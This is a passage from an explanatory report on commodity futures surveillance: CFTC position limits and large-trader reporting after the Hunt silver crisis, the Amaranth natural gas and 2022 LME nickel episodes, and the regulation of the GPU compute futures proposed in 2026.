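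The CFTC's *Ownership and Control Reports, Forms 102/102S, 40/40S, and 71* (2013) introduced this test, partly because a trader can disrupt a market without holding a large position at the end of the day. It also let the agency match its trade records, which had contained account numbers but no traders' names, with its records of large positions, which had contained names but not those account numbers. In November 2011 the agency was receiving an average of 7.4 million trade records and 617,000 position records a day, far too many for its staff to match by hand.

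The CFTC can next require Dana to complete Form 40. She must list the companies she controls that trade futures, anyone outside her business who controls her trading, and anyone else who influences it. A company would also have to name its parent companies and every owner with a stake of 10 percent or more. Dana must also disclose any "express or implied agreement or understanding" with other people about the trading. Investigators wanted to know whether the Hunts and the Conti group had such an agreement or understanding, but a form can help reveal one only if the trader answers honestly.

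CFTC staff then add the accounts together. The eCFR's *Reports by Traders* treats every position a trader holds, controls or has a financial interest in as part of a single account, even if the positions are at different brokers. Dana's two reported accounts come to 930 contracts, and she still appears to be within the limit.

As a check, the exchange tells the CFTC each clearing broker's total contracts. The CFTC says its staff ask the exchange for an explanation if a broker's reported large traders hold more than the broker's total, or if a broker has a very big total but hardly any large traders. Neither applies to broker C, whose 140 contracts for Dana are mixed in with those of its other customers.

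The CFTC can find the missing contracts through a *special call*, an order to a trader to report all her futures and options at every broker. Dana has one business day to answer. Her reply shows 1,070 contracts, which breaks the limit. But the staff need a reason to make the call. A speculator who wanted to avoid the daily reports could hold 1,043 contracts at seven brokers, 149 at each, and buy fewer than 50 a day from any of them. That would be illegal, but the routine reports would not reveal it.

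A special call can also extend beyond the exchange. Anyone with a reportable futures position must keep records of related dealings in the physical commodity, in private contracts and on foreign exchanges, and must hand them over on request. Suppose Dana sells 70 contracts to get back to the limit, but her records show that she also owns 16 million ounces of deliverable silver. Then

L + H − S = 5 million + 16 million − 20 million = 1 million ounces.

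A trader can obey the position limit while holders of short positions still need a million ounces of silver that only she can supply. No position limit requires her to sell the metal. If she owned the silver but no futures, these reporting rules would not apply to her.

The CFTC has other ways to deal with a large trader. John Mielke, who ran its market surveillance, explained them to London bullion dealers in the LBMA's *CTFC Surveillance of the Silver Market*. Staff telephone traders to ask what they intend or to warn them to trade responsibly, which in Mielke's view settles many problems early. If that fails, the agency normally lets the exchange act first. It can also use its emergency powers to order the exchange to act, but it has rarely done so.

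### What other traders can see

The law bars the CFTC from publishing a person's positions except in limited circumstances, and the agency gives traders confidential code numbers. It publishes only totals, in the weekly *Commitments of Traders* report. Someone thinking of selling silver short can see how many contracts the large traders hold altogether, but can't see that Dana is one of those traders.

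Minpeco, the Peruvian company that sold silver short while the Hunts were buying, would have the same difficulty today. There are good reasons to keep positions secret. Rivals could exploit a trader whose position they knew, and a refiner's hedges would reveal a lot about its business. But secrecy also means that only regulators can respond to a dangerous position, and in 1979 they hesitated.

Official agencies now share more information with one another. After the crisis, the CFTC began surveillance meetings with the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the SEC, to be held at least quarterly, and set up formal arrangements for exchanging data. It also tightened the rules for brokers. An account in deficit began to count against a broker's capital after one business day instead of two. The agency also restricted the kind of borrowing the Hunts had relied on, in which a customer pledged a physical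 commodity to pay the margin on long futures.

### Why hedgers may exceed the limit

The law has exempted hedgers from position limits since 1936. Suppose a refiner owns 10 million ounces of silver and sells 2,000 contracts short. If the price falls by $1, its silver loses $10 million in value and its futures gain the same amount. A limit of 1,000 contracts would leave half of its silver unprotected. Helping businesses reduce this kind of risk is a major purpose of futures markets.

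At first the exemption covered only futures that offset purchases or sales of the physical commodity. Since 1974 the CFTC has had to define hedging broadly enough to include a business's legitimate expected needs. For example, a manufacturer that will need silver next year can buy futures now. The broader definition makes the exemption more useful but harder to police, because inspectors can't count next year's orders the way they can count bars in a vault. Mielke wrote that traders who need more than the limit must periodically submit data to justify the exemption.

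A genuine hedge can still strain a market. Philipp Brothers' hedge in January 1980 was six times Comex's new limit for all months combined, and the firm still feared running out of cash. The House Committee on Agriculture wanted the CFTC to watch the largest hedgers and tell Congress about any "unwarranted price pressures" they caused.

### Foreign accounts

The CFTC told Congress that any repeat of the silver disruption would involve foreign accounts. The House Committee on Agriculture found that people who traded through foreign omnibus accounts had often avoided or ignored the reporting rules. The committee thought the CFTC already had the authority to make them report and should use it. But it saw a risk that stricter demands would drive foreign traders away from US markets or lead other governments to retaliate against American traders.

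The CFTC's investigation of Naji Nahas, the Brazilian investor in the Conti group, showed how weak that authority could be. By the agency's account, he had bought about ten million ounces of bullion as well as futures, and he may have controlled large holdings in other people's names. In May 1983 the CFTC issued a subpoena ordering him to come to Washington with his documents. The State Department advised that a Brazilian lawyer could deliver it, and in June one left copies with the receptionist at Nahas's office and the doormen of his apartment building in São Paulo.

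Nahas ignored the subpoena and then a US court order to comply with it. The court froze his American assets, about $12 million worth of art, and held him in contempt. It set a fine of $5,000 a day, rising to $10,000, and threatened to issue an arrest warrant. Brazil's foreign ministry and 35 members of its Congress protested.

In July 1984 a federal appeals court canceled the order to comply, the freeze and the contempt ruling. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nahas*, Judge Tamm (1984) pointed out that the statute let the CFTC summon witnesses "from any place in the United States or any State" but did not mention foreign countries. Serving a compulsory order on a foreigner abroad without the host country's consent would violate international law, and the court would not assume that Congress had intended this. It added that Congress could grant the power if it did so clearly.

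The CFTC asked for that. It argued that the ruling had created a safe haven for people who broke US futures law, according to *Long-Arm Powers for the CFTC* (1986). It could already make special calls on foreign traders for information, but even its most severe penalties could not guarantee that they would provide it. In November 1986 Congress extended the subpoena power to "any foreign country or jurisdiction," according to the U.S. Code's *Enforcement powers of Commission* (1996). The CFTC's commissioners must approve each such subpoena in advance.

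The amendment removed the legal obstacle that had saved Nahas, but a US court still has little power over someone who has no property in the United States and does not want to trade there. In *Serving Subpoenas Abroad Pursuant to the Futures Trading Act of 1986*, McGonagle (1986) looked for a way to serve these subpoenas without offending other governments.

The current rules put more of the reporting burden on firms that want access to US markets. Foreign brokers must file the same daily reports as American ones. A broker that carries a reportable omnibus account must report it, and the foreign firm behind the account must identify large or active customers within it on request.

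None of these rules gives the CFTC routine information about physical silver held abroad. Mielke noted that the London and New York markets accept many of the same brands of bar and that moving silver between them costs little relative to its value, so a trader could use both markets in one scheme. When CFTC staff have questions about holdings in London, they consult British regulators and ask American firms that trade there.

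### Do limits prevent manipulation?

Official conclusions about silver were cautious. In 1980 the CFTC said that limits "may have" prevented the disruption, and the House Committee on Agriculture wrote that reasonable limits "could have helped." Firms that opposed the 1981 rule said the CFTC had not shown that limits protect a market, and that a rule based on events in silver made little sense for commodities with large and dependable supplies. The agency replied that Congress had already found excessive speculation harmful and that regulators had many years of experience with limits, which supported the legal case for the rule better than it showed that limits work.

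A wheat episode a few months before the Hunts' main purchases supports the doubters. Wheat had been under a federal position limit since 1938. In March 1979, with four days of trading left in the Chicago contract, four traders held 87 percent of the long positions, more than three times the deliverable supply. Two of them worked for the same firm. The previous harvest had been extremely small, and a transport shortage kept wheat from elsewhere out of Chicago.

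The CFTC ordered trading to stop, the exchange won an injunction against the order, and the contract expired with only small price changes. The House Committee on Agriculture thought the evidence that the traders had distorted the price was "not very strong." But the limit had not kept the traders from being able to squeeze the shorts. A limit fixed in bushels offers less protection after a bad harvest, which is a good argument for linking spot-month limits to the deliverable supply.

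The Hunts' soybean trading shows that a position limit doesn't always stop traders from exceeding it, but can make enforcement faster. The CFTC sued the family the same year they exceeded the soybean limit, whereas its silver case, which required proof of manipulation, took five years to bring.

The industry's oldest objection is that limits drive away the speculators whom hedgers need. If a farmer sells futures to protect a crop, somebody must buy them. In the 1920s, the president of the Kansas City Board of Trade warned that regulation would reduce speculation and make hedging "a most difficult thing." Herbert Hoover, who had run the wartime food administration, supported limits because he thought small speculators' trades tend to cancel out and the danger comes when one person controls most of the trading. If he was right, a limit that only the largest traders reach should do little harm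 to hedgers. He also testified that there had been no manipulation of corn while the wartime cap was in force, but this is weak evidence because the government controlled much of the food trade at the time.

The history of silver since 1980 cannot show whether position limits prevent corners, because limits, reporting and the rules for brokers all changed within a few years of one another. The case for limits is strongest in the spot month, where their effect is largely mechanical, since a speculator with fewer contracts needs more metal to corner the market. The case is weaker for other months. The CFTC seems to have agreed, because it tripled the silver limits in 1984 and stopped requiring fixed limits outside the spot month in 1992. This is close to what its own economists had recommended in 1977.

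### The reporting rules in 2026

Brokers still file the daily reports, but in an old format. In June 2024 the CFTC adopted a more detailed format to replace its 80-character records, and firms were supposed to switch by June 3, 2026. The trade association FIA complained that more than six months after publishing the rule, the agency had not opened its website for testing, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Extends Large Trader Reporting Compliance Date for FCMs and DCMs*. In January 2026 CFTC staff gave firms more time, provided they keep using the old format. The new deadline is July 26, 2027, according to CME Group's *Position Reporting Under CFTC Part 17*.

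Some newer exchanges let customers trade without a broker, so there is no broker to file the usual report. In September 2026 the CFTC (2026) announced that its staff would allow one of these exchanges, Electron Exchange, to report on behalf of the traders who use it directly.

The CFTC plans to publish its public totals, the *Commitments of Traders* report, twice a week instead of once by the end of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC to Double Commitments of Traders Report Frequency by End of 2026* (2026). Srinivasan (2026) reports in *CFTC to publish commitment of traders report bi-weekly after agricultural market feedback* that the figures will be two days old instead of three when they are published.

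In 2011, the CFTC began requiring large-trader reports on swaps in physical commodities so that it could see private contracts alongside futures. It dropped this requirement in July 2026, according to Traders Magazine's *CFTC Drops Reporting Requirements for Physical Commodity Swaps* (2026). Dealers must still send records of individual swaps to data repositories, and the CFTC can work out a trader's total from them, but it no longer receives a separate report of each large position.

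## Positions held outside the exchange: Amaranth in 2006 and nickel in 2022

A trader can often make the same bet through futures or through a contract that the futures exchange doesn't see. In 2006 the hedge fund Amaranth obeyed an order to cut its natural gas futures, then rebuilt the position on a venue that had no position limits. In March 2022 the price of nickel rose by more than 270 percent in three trading days, while the largest short positions were held partly or wholly through private contracts with banks. In both cases the exchange was monitoring large positions but could see only part of these.

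### Two markets for the same gas

Amaranth Advisors managed about $8 billion. It bought natural gas contracts for winter delivery and sold contracts for summer and fall, betting that winter gas would become more expensive relative to gas for other months. In *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the fund's trading from millions of records.

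Amaranth traded natural gas contracts on two exchanges. The New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) offered gas futures under CFTC regulation. The Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), an electronic market, offered swaps that paid out in cash based on the final price of the NYMEX contract. Traders treated the futures and swaps as interchangeable, and their prices were nearly identical until the last half hour of a contract's life.

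The law regulated ICE much less strictly than NYMEX. In 2000, at the request of the energy company Enron and others, Congress had exempted electronic energy exchanges used by large traders from most CFTC oversight. ICE had no position limits or accountability levels, and no duty to watch for manipulation.

At times Amaranth held 40 percent of all outstanding NYMEX contracts for the winter of 2006–07, and 75 percent of those for November. NYMEX's accountability level was 12,000 contracts in any one month. Amaranth exceeded its level almost every month, and NYMEX repeatedly reviewed the position and raised the level. In February and May, the fund also broke the much tighter limit on expiring contracts and received warning letters for doing so.

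These reviews covered only NYMEX. On July 24, 2006, when the exchange carried out one of them, Amaranth's positions for three of the delivery months were as follows (a minus sign means short):

| Delivery month | Contracts on NYMEX | Contracts on ICE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | −54,074 | −16,879 | −70,953 |
| October 2006 | 24,136 | −21,881 | 2,255 |
| January 2007 | 48,692 | 25,605 | 74,297 |

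NYMEX could see about three quarters of Amaranth's September position and two thirds of its January one. The October figure was more misleading, because Amaranth looked like a big buyer when it had almost no net position.

### The order to cut

On August 8, NYMEX told Amaranth that its share of the September futures, about 45 percent, was too large. The exchange was generally comfortable with about a third. Amaranth began moving its short position from September into October, and NYMEX objected to that too. By August 11 the fund had cut its September futures from about 54,000 contracts to 22,000, and NYMEX was satisfied.

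Meanwhile, Amaranth was selling September swaps on ICE. By August 29, the last day of trading in the September contract, it was short about 105,000 September contracts, almost 50% more than in July. Most of these were on ICE. As with the Hunts' conversion of silver futures into bullion, anyone watching only the futures would have thought the trader was reducing its position. Brian Hunter, Amaranth's chief energy trader, had told another trader in April that one nice thing about ICE was that "there are no expiration limits."

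NYMEX calculated the September contract's final price from trades in the last half hour, and it worried that heavy trading by Amaranth would distort that price. It asked the fund to trade in an orderly way, and Amaranth stopped at about 1:15 p.m. But another hedge fund, Centaurus, had been buying heavily, mostly on ICE, and it kept buying. The price rose by about 60 cents in the last hour. Each cent was worth $10 million on a position of 100,000 contracts, and Amaranth lost nearly $600 million that day.

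The fund's margin requirements rose by $944 million the next day and passed $3 billion on September 8. It could no longer afford to buy more winter gas, and its buying had been helping to support the price. The price gap between the March and April 2007 contracts, on which the fund had made one of its biggest bets, shrank from $2.49 on August 25 to 58 cents on September 21. By then Amaranth had sold its energy positions to JPMorgan Chase, its clearing broker, and Citadel, another hedge fund. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations put the loss on natural gas at over $2 billion between late August and mid-September. A news report, *Amaranth distorted US natgas prices* (2007), put the fund's losses before it folded at $6.4 billion.

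### Who knew about the swaps

ICE had the missing information, since its records identified the customer behind each trade. JPMorgan could see both markets because it collected margin for both. That gave it a better view than any of the Hunts' twenty or so brokers had had, and by August 23 the bank had decided it needed to raise Amaranth's energy risk at a more senior level. But neither firm had to tell NYMEX anything, and NYMEX had no legal power to make them.

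The CFTC could obtain data from an exempt exchange by issuing a special call. After one such call, ICE began supplying data on its clearing members' gas positions in October 2006, a month after Amaranth collapsed, but the CFTC said the request was not meant for regular surveillance of ICE's own contracts. Even if the agency had learned the full size of Amaranth's position in August, it would have had no authority to limit the part held on ICE.

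The hidden swaps are a better explanation for the failure of the August 8 order than for NYMEX's delay in giving it. The subcommittee concluded that by the end of May, Amaranth's share of NYMEX contracts alone justified making it cut back. In June, NYMEX officials calculated that Amaranth held 46 percent of the August futures. When they added options and swaps traded on NYMEX to both Amaranth's position and the market total, its share fell to 22 percent, and they took no action. Whether a trader exceeds a market-share threshold therefore depends heavily on what the regulator counts as the market.

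How far Amaranth moved prices is also uncertain. The subcommittee blamed it for most of the unusually wide gap between winter and summer prices, and heard from a Georgia gas authority whose customers lost $18 million on hedges bought at those prices. There is good evidence that Amaranth moved prices on particular days, when it traded heavily and the gap jumped. The subcommittee could not separate the effect of Amaranth's selling from that of a decline in the price of physical gas when the September contract fell in late August.

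### Bringing swaps into the reports

NYMEX first tried asking traders about their positions elsewhere. From February 2007, anyone who wanted an exemption from the limit on expiring gas contracts had to disclose positions of more than 1,000 contracts on other exchanges. Only two applicants disclosed any in the first few months. The subcommittee warned that such demands might drive traders to venues that required less disclosure.

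In early 2007, ICE voluntarily began giving the CFTC daily records of its trades. The agency's computers could not combine these with NYMEX's records, so a team combined them by hand each day.

Congress changed the law in 2008. Berkovitz explains that the new act required exempt exchanges to adopt position limits or accountability levels for any contract that the CFTC found to perform a "significant price discovery function," meaning that trading in it helps to set prices elsewhere. A gas swap that moved in step with NYMEX futures was an obvious candidate. The earlier law had allowed the CFTC to make a similar finding, but it never did, and the finding would only have required the exchange to publish prices and volumes.

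Privately negotiated swaps remained a gap until 2011, when the CFTC began collecting large-trader reports on commodity swaps. Until the reports ended in July 2026, CFTC staff could use them to add a trader's swaps to its futures, which nobody had done in time for Amaranth.

### How a private contract reaches the exchange

The London Metal Exchange (LME) is the world's largest market for industrial metals. Each nickel contract, or lot, covers six tonnes of refined metal. The exchange's members, mainly banks and brokers, trade on it and also make private (over-the-counter) contracts with customers at prices tied to the LME's.

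Suppose a nickel producer sells 10,000 tonnes forward to a bank at $20,000 a tonne, to protect itself against a fall in the price. The bank would lose money if the price fell, so it sells the same amount short on the LME. The exchange sees the bank's short position of 10,000 tonnes but has no record of the producer.

If the price rises to $50,000, the bank must pay $300 million in margin on its LME position and can demand the same amount from the producer. If the producer cannot pay, the bank faces further losses on the LME position with nobody to cover them. The bank's safest course is to buy back its 1,667 lots at once, which pushes the price higher and leads to more margin calls for everyone else who is short. This is a short squeeze, and it can happen without anyone trying to cause it.

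### The nickel shorts

Tsingshan, a Chinese company and the world's largest nickel producer, had a short position of over 150,000 tonnes. About 30,000 tonnes of this was on the LME, according to BloombergQuint's *JPMorgan Is the Biggest Counterparty for Nickel Tycoon’s Short Bets*. The other four fifths was in private contracts with banks. JPMorgan alone was the counterparty for about 50,000 tonnes, according to The Standard's *Nickel king short sells with losses*.

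Other large holders also had short positions outside the exchange. The London Metal Exchange's *LME Group Response to Oliver Wyman Independent Review* (2023) gives the findings of Oliver Wyman, the consultancy that investigated the crisis for the exchange. It names no firms and puts the largest short position at 24,000 lots, or 144,000 tonnes, a little less than the press figure for Tsingshan. Of the ten largest short positions, three were entirely in private contracts, two were entirely on the exchange, and five were mixed, with an average of 52 percent in private contracts. The typical large holder dealt with five exchange members, and one dealt with twelve.

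LME managers told Oliver Wyman that the large positions they had looked into had seemed to be held entirely on the exchange. At least one member also said it could not judge its own risk properly without knowing how much its customers held elsewhere.

Producers usually sell short to hedge, but many of these hedges were imperfect. Half the world's nickel supply is nickel pig iron, a low-grade product with no futures market of its own, so some of its producers hedge with LME contracts for refined metal. By March 3, 2022, the LME price was $6,700 a tonne above the price of nickel in pig iron. A producer in this situation loses more on the hedge than it gains on its product, and cannot settle the contract by delivering what it makes.

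The legal limits on positions did not help, because none of the largest positions broke them. On paper, the limits covered private contracts as well as exchange ones, but they allowed a customer to hold 25,150 lots in the month of delivery and 80,200 in other months. The delivery-month limit was equivalent to about 151,000 tonnes, while LME warehouses held only 80,000 tonnes of available nickel on February 24. The American formula would have allowed roughly a quarter of that stock, or about 3,300 lots.

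### Three trading days in March

Nickel rose along with other metals after Russia, a major producer, invaded Ukraine on February 24. On Friday, March 4, smaller producers and traders began buying back their short positions, and nickel started rising faster than the other metals. On Monday it rose 69 percent, to $50,300 a tonne. That was nearly five times the largest daily rise of the previous twenty years.

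By then several of the biggest short holders had stopped paying margin on their private contracts. Two customers missed more than $2 billion in payments. Banks and brokers trading for themselves did 46 percent of the buying between March 4 and 8, and most of that buying came from firms whose customers had missed payments. The LME's members met nearly $16 billion in margin calls from its clearinghouse.

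Early on March 8, the nickel price rose from about $70,000 to more than $100,000 in 24 minutes. Short holders bought back only about 1,400 lots that morning, but hardly anyone was willing to sell. The two main buyers stopped when the price passed $100,000, and within minutes it fell to about $80,000. The LME suspended trading at 8:15 a.m. It kept the nickel market closed for eight days and canceled every trade made on March 8, according to City AM's *FCA fines London Metal Exchange £9.2m over 2022 nickel volatility*.

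The cancellation wiped out the profits of anyone who had sold near the peak. The hedge fund Elliott Associates and the trading firm Jane Street sued, but the High Court ruled that the exchange had acted lawfully (Macfarlanes, *FCA fines London Metal Exchange in first enforcement action against RIE*).

In March 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British markets regulator, fined the London Metal Exchange (LME) £9,245,900 (*Final Notice*, 2025), the first fine of its kind against a UK exchange. During the most volatile period of nickel trading in 2022, the exchange's operations staff disabled its price bands, which reject orders too far from recent prices. They did this to let the price keep rising, and nobody alerted senior managers.

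### What the exchange could have found out

In its response to the fine, the London Metal Exchange accepted that better controls would have slowed the rise in nickel prices. It also stressed that the FCA had identified very large private positions as the main cause, and that the exchange could not see those positions at the time.

The London Metal Exchange (LME) had several reasons to ask about Tsingshan's private positions. According to Argus Media, LME chief executive Matthew Chamberlain told the High Court that a 2019 investigation had shown that Tsingshan made "significant use of the OTC market." In 2021 the LME considered requiring reports of private positions, but dropped the idea when members complained that they already reported them to regulators and other bodies. In February 2022, three weeks before the crisis, Bloomberg reported that Tsingshan had a large short position.

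The exchange's own data also contained signs of the private contracts, because when a bank hedged one on the LME, the hedge appeared in the bank's account. On March 4, the five largest short positions on the exchange all exceeded the nickel accountability level of 6,000 lots. The LME followed up mainly when someone held too much for a single delivery date, because it was looking for traders who might corner the market on that date. It did not routinely question holders whose total across all dates was too high. The London Metal Exchange review concluded that asking about these totals could have revealed the private contracts behind them.

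Surveillance designed to catch corners was therefore poorly suited to this danger. Tsingshan had sold nickel it expected to produce and had not accumulated a scarce supply. In the formula used for silver, L and H measure what a buyer can claim or withhold, but the nickel producers were sellers, and a rising price threatened to bankrupt them. There was some concentration among buyers, with three entities owning 89 percent of the nickel available in LME warehouses and the largest long position at 27,000 lots. Oliver Wyman's published report left open whether anyone had abused the market, but it found that most of the net buying came from traders with short positions and the banks exposed to them.

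In 2021 the LME already had the legal power to make its members report private positions, because it can set conditions for them. It used that power after the crisis, requiring weekly reports despite members' objections. The FCA has since endorsed giving exchanges this data. The FCA can also intervene in private contracts itself, and the Treasury planned to amend those powers so that the regulator could more effectively order a trader to reduce a position.

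The review recommended that members also report large missed margin calls. It recommended that the exchange total each customer's positions across all members, together with that customer's futures, so that a position split among twelve banks would appear as one.

### A counterparty with a duty to report

In both cases, other firms had accurate records of the hidden position. ICE and JPMorgan knew about Amaranth's swaps, and each bank knew about its own nickel contracts. They needed up-to-date figures to collect margin, and the banks stood to lose money if a customer defaulted. A reporting rule could therefore rely on existing records that did not depend on the trader's honesty.

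The rule also has to apply to the firm that keeps the records. The LME can demand reports from its members because they want to trade there, but it has no such leverage over two outside companies that sign a contract with each other at LME prices. Reports alone would not have stopped Amaranth, which could keep moving its position from one exchange to the other until both applied the same limit.

The Hunts' bullion is harder to fit into such a system. A swap lasts for months, so the other party has a reason to keep track of it. A dealer who sells silver bars for cash knows the buyer and the amount at the time of sale, but has no reason to find out later whether the buyer still owns them. A warehouse or lender may know about some of the metal, but if the owner has paid in full and stores it privately, nobody else may be able to report the whole holding.

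## Compute futures in 2026

The position limits and reporting rules that followed the silver crisis would apply directly to compute if a US exchange listed futures on it. On August 11, CME Group (2026) announced two compute futures contracts with Silicon Data, a company that publishes prices for graphics processing units (GPUs). The contracts track the hourly rent of Nvidia GPUs, one for the H100 and one for the newer B200. CME planned to open trading on October 5, but the CFTC had not finished its review by then.

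### One GPU for one month

Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU running day and night for a month. CME Group's notice, *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), quotes prices in dollars per GPU-hour, so a one-cent move changes the value of a contract by $7.30. Traders could buy or sell contracts for any of the next 36 months on NYMEX, the CME exchange where Amaranth traded natural gas.

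Both contracts settle in cash. Suppose a start-up needs one H100 for March and buys a March contract at $3.00 an hour. If the final index price is $3.40, the start-up receives 40 cents for each of 730 hours, or $292. It still has to rent the GPU, which costs $2,482 for the month at $3.40 an hour. The $292 reduces its net cost to $2,190, or $3.00 an hour. If every provider is fully booked, the start-up still receives the $292 but can't rent a GPU.

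These contracts are settled in cash, so nobody can use them to take delivery of compute the way the Hunts took delivery of silver. L in the earlier formula, the amount of metal that short sellers had to deliver, is therefore zero here however many contracts a trader holds, and buying up GPUs cannot leave short sellers unable to deliver. The danger is that someone could move the index, which would change what every holder pays or receives.

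Traders have one indirect route to real GPUs, because CME's fee schedule for the contracts includes exchanges for physicals. The Hunts used these private deals to swap silver futures for bullion. A trader might similarly swap compute futures for a GPU rental agreement, but only if an owner agreed. In July 2026, Architect Financial Technologies (2026) announced a partnership with Compute Desk, an index company, to create a market for these exchanges. Compute Desk has since raised $45 million, partly to develop technology for physical delivery (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

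A contract that required delivery would make corners possible again, and they might be easier in compute because nobody can store GPU-hours. Short sellers of silver could melt down silverware, given time, but a seller who owed GPU-hours in March could not deliver unused hours from February. The lack of storage also makes hoarding expensive, because a trader who kept GPUs off the market would lose the rent on them every hour. Even under a delivery contract, a buyer would probably get only temporary use of somebody else's chip, since the CFTC expects most compute contracts to be based on rented capacity.

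### Missing limits

CME's notice lists no position limit, accountability level or reportable level for either the H100 or the B200 contract. The federal limits adopted in 2020 don't cover compute, so any cap would have to come from the exchange. CME Group's *FAQ Related to Position Limits, Position Accountability and Reportable Levels* explains that the exchange applies limits to a trader's net position and adds some related contracts together. CME does not say in the notice whether it would do this for H100 and B200 positions.

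Choosing a limit would be harder than it was for silver, where the usual cap is a quarter of the deliverable supply. The CFTC has asked the public how to estimate that supply for compute. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the companies in the H100 index rent out 40,000 of the chips on demand and that a million exist in all. A cap of a quarter would allow 10,000 contracts based on the smaller figure and 250,000 based on the larger, or more than six contracts for every GPU whose rent helps set the price. The smaller figure is the safer basis, because a trader needs to influence only those rentals to change the settlement. NYMEX faced a similar choice when it measured Amaranth's share of the gas market.

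The reportable level could be as low as the CFTC's minimum of 25 contracts, or about $55,000 of compute rental at $3 an hour. At that level, the reports would include some small start-ups.

### A review without a published decision

CME's plans for compute futures first became public in May, according to Kutler (2026). On August 21 the CFTC requested public comment on compute derivatives in general. Its chairman, Michael Selig, called the request the "first step" toward clear rules for American compute markets, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing Compute Derivatives* (2026).

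CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, questioned the CFTC's long review when Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). The CFTC then extended its review of the two contracts to November 9, citing "novel or complex issues" and the open consultation (EconoTimes, 2026, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*). On October 23, Duffy was still hoping for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). In mid-November, after the new deadline, CME's product page still described the contracts as pending regulatory review.

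*CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026) describes rival contracts planned by Architect and ICE, each based on a different price benchmark. On November 18 Srinivasan named the exchanges Architect and Nodal among those seeking approval. If several of these contracts succeed, a trader could hold related positions on different exchanges, as Amaranth did when it rebuilt its gas position on ICE in 2006, and a regulator would have to add them up. That should be easier now than it was then, provided that the CFTC supervises all of the exchanges.

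### Who could move the index?

US law allows a futures exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation." Whether a cash-settled contract meets this standard depends mostly on the price used to settle it. CFTC guidance requires that price to be reliable, public and timely, and to come from a liquid market that is hard to manipulate.

Compute rentals may not meet that standard yet, because most spending is through private deals and, in the CFTC's preliminary view, prices differ widely by provider, region and contract. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, the two Silicon Data indexes measure only on-demand rents at "neoclouds" (specialist GPU rental companies) and exclude the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Long private leases and the chips that companies keep for their own use would therefore affect the indexes only indirectly.

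The CFTC said a provider might distort such an index by changing its advertised price, moving GPUs onto or off a marketplace that the index uses, or making or refusing deals during the hours that count toward it.

Suppose a rental company owns 100,000 H100s. It has leased 95,000 privately at fixed prices, rents out the other 5,000 on demand at $3 an hour each, and holds 20,000 long futures contracts. If it withdraws the 5,000 GPUs for a day, it loses $360,000 in rent. If the shortage raises the final index price by 10 cents, it gains $1.46 million on its futures. But if the contracts settled on the average price over the whole month, the company might have to keep the GPUs idle for 30 days, at a cost of $10.8 million, and the scheme would lose money. Settling on an average over many days and many providers would therefore protect better against this scheme than a limit on futures alone.

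Large-trader reports would help to catch this company by showing its 20,000 contracts, but CFTC staff would have to demand its rental records to find the idle GPUs. The agency asked whether exchanges should instead have a standing agreement to share information with every provider and marketplace that feeds the index. It also asked whether it should permit contracts based on prices it might be unable to observe or verify.

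Wong and Graham (2026), in *GPU compute derivatives are put to the test*, cite Libor and onion futures as warnings. Banks manipulated Libor, an interest-rate benchmark, through the figures they submitted for it, and Congress banned onion futures in 1958 after traders had cornered the Chicago market. Libor is the closer parallel for a cash-settled contract, since the banks that submitted the figures also held positions that depended on the result. A similar concern could arise if DRW, a large trading firm that backs the index company Silicon Data, traded the new futures, because it would then have an interest in both the price and the company that calculates it.

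The CFTC received more than 100 responses, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026). The Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group associated with a cryptocurrency trading platform, wanted the agency to allow any index that meets reliability standards. The group also proposed market surveillance, limits on positions and borrowing, and disclosure of how each index works, according to EconoTimes. *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives* (Lai, 2026) reported that Ornn AI, a compute infrastructure company, argued that existing law is enough if the CFTC applies it flexibly and keeps the protections against manipulation and distorted settlement.

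Both groups want the market to exist, and their safeguards are sensible. But position limits and surveillance of futures would do little to limit a provider's control over its own prices. Allowing several indexes would make each one less important, though it could divide trading among contracts so thinly traded that they are easy to manipulate.

### Contracts held and chips owned

The table shows what the CFTC would learn about four hypothetical companies if it approved the contracts and every large position appeared in its reports.

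| Company | GPUs owned | Contracts for March | What the CFTC sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer that trains on its own chips | 100,000 | none | nothing |
| Hedge fund betting on higher rents | none | 100,000 long | the largest buyer in the market |
| GPU rental company hedging part of its fleet | 100,000 | 20,000 short | a large seller |
| Start-up that rents its GPUs | none | 2,000 long | a medium-sized buyer |

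The AI developer's single cluster of 100,000 H100s would be at the threshold in the 2023 executive order, but the developer files no reports. It doesn't pay rent for its GPUs or collect rent on them, so it has little reason to trade the futures. Surveillance staff would watch the hedge fund most closely, even though it could not use its contracts to train a model.

Compute also differs from silver in the direction of the positions. The Hunts' accumulation appeared in the reports as a huge long position, but a company that has bought GPUs to rent out loses money when rents fall, so its natural hedge is to sell futures. Buyers who hedge are mostly companies that lack GPUs and worry about the cost of renting them. A regulator who looked for hoarding among the largest long positions would therefore be looking at the wrong companies.

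Even a hedger's position is a poor guide to the size of its GPU fleet. A report of 36,000 contracts could represent 36,000 GPUs for one month or 1,000 GPUs for three years. CFTC staff could tell these apart because brokers report each delivery month separately, but they would not know what share of its GPUs the company had hedged, where the chips were, whether a fast network connected them, or what anyone was running on them. A company that hedged through a private swap with a bank might not appear by name in the reports, since the futures position would belong to the bank, as with the nickel producers.

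The CFTC's power to demand a reportable trader's physical records would help more. For the rental company in the table, those records would probably include its leases, which staff could use to estimate much of its fleet. But the power exists to police futures trading, and a company could avoid it by holding fewer contracts. None of the questions in the CFTC's consultation concerns what a customer might build with the compute.

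### What a public price would add

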